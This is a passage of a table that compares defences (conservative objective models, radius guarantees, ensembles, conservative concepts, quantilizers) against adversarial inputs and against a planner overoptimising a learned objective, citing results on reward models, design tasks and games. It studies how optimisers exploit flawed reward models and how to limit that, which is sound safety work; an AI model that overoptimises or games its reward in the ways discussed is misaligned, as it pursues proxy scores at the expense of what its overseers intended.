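| Conservative objective models | Should help if the attacker wants a high score; may hurt if the attacker wants a low one | Helps within the search distance used in training | Trabucco and colleagues: highest average on seven design tasks, but median designs can be poor; no test on image attacks |
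| Guarantee within a radius | Works, with proof, inside the radius | No protection from distant outcomes | Mathematical proof |
| Ensembles | Help against quirks of one network | Slow overoptimisation but don't prevent it | Tests on reward models and design tasks; shared errors remain |
| Conservative concepts | Should stop false positives but add false negatives | Promising if the planner can afford to reject good options | Mostly argument; robust classifiers accept a narrower set of pictures |
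| Quantilizers | No protection, because the attacker controls the search | Limit expected harm if ordinary behaviour is safe and the unstated effects are only harmful | Proof, and Carey: better than maximising in three games, better than imitation in one |
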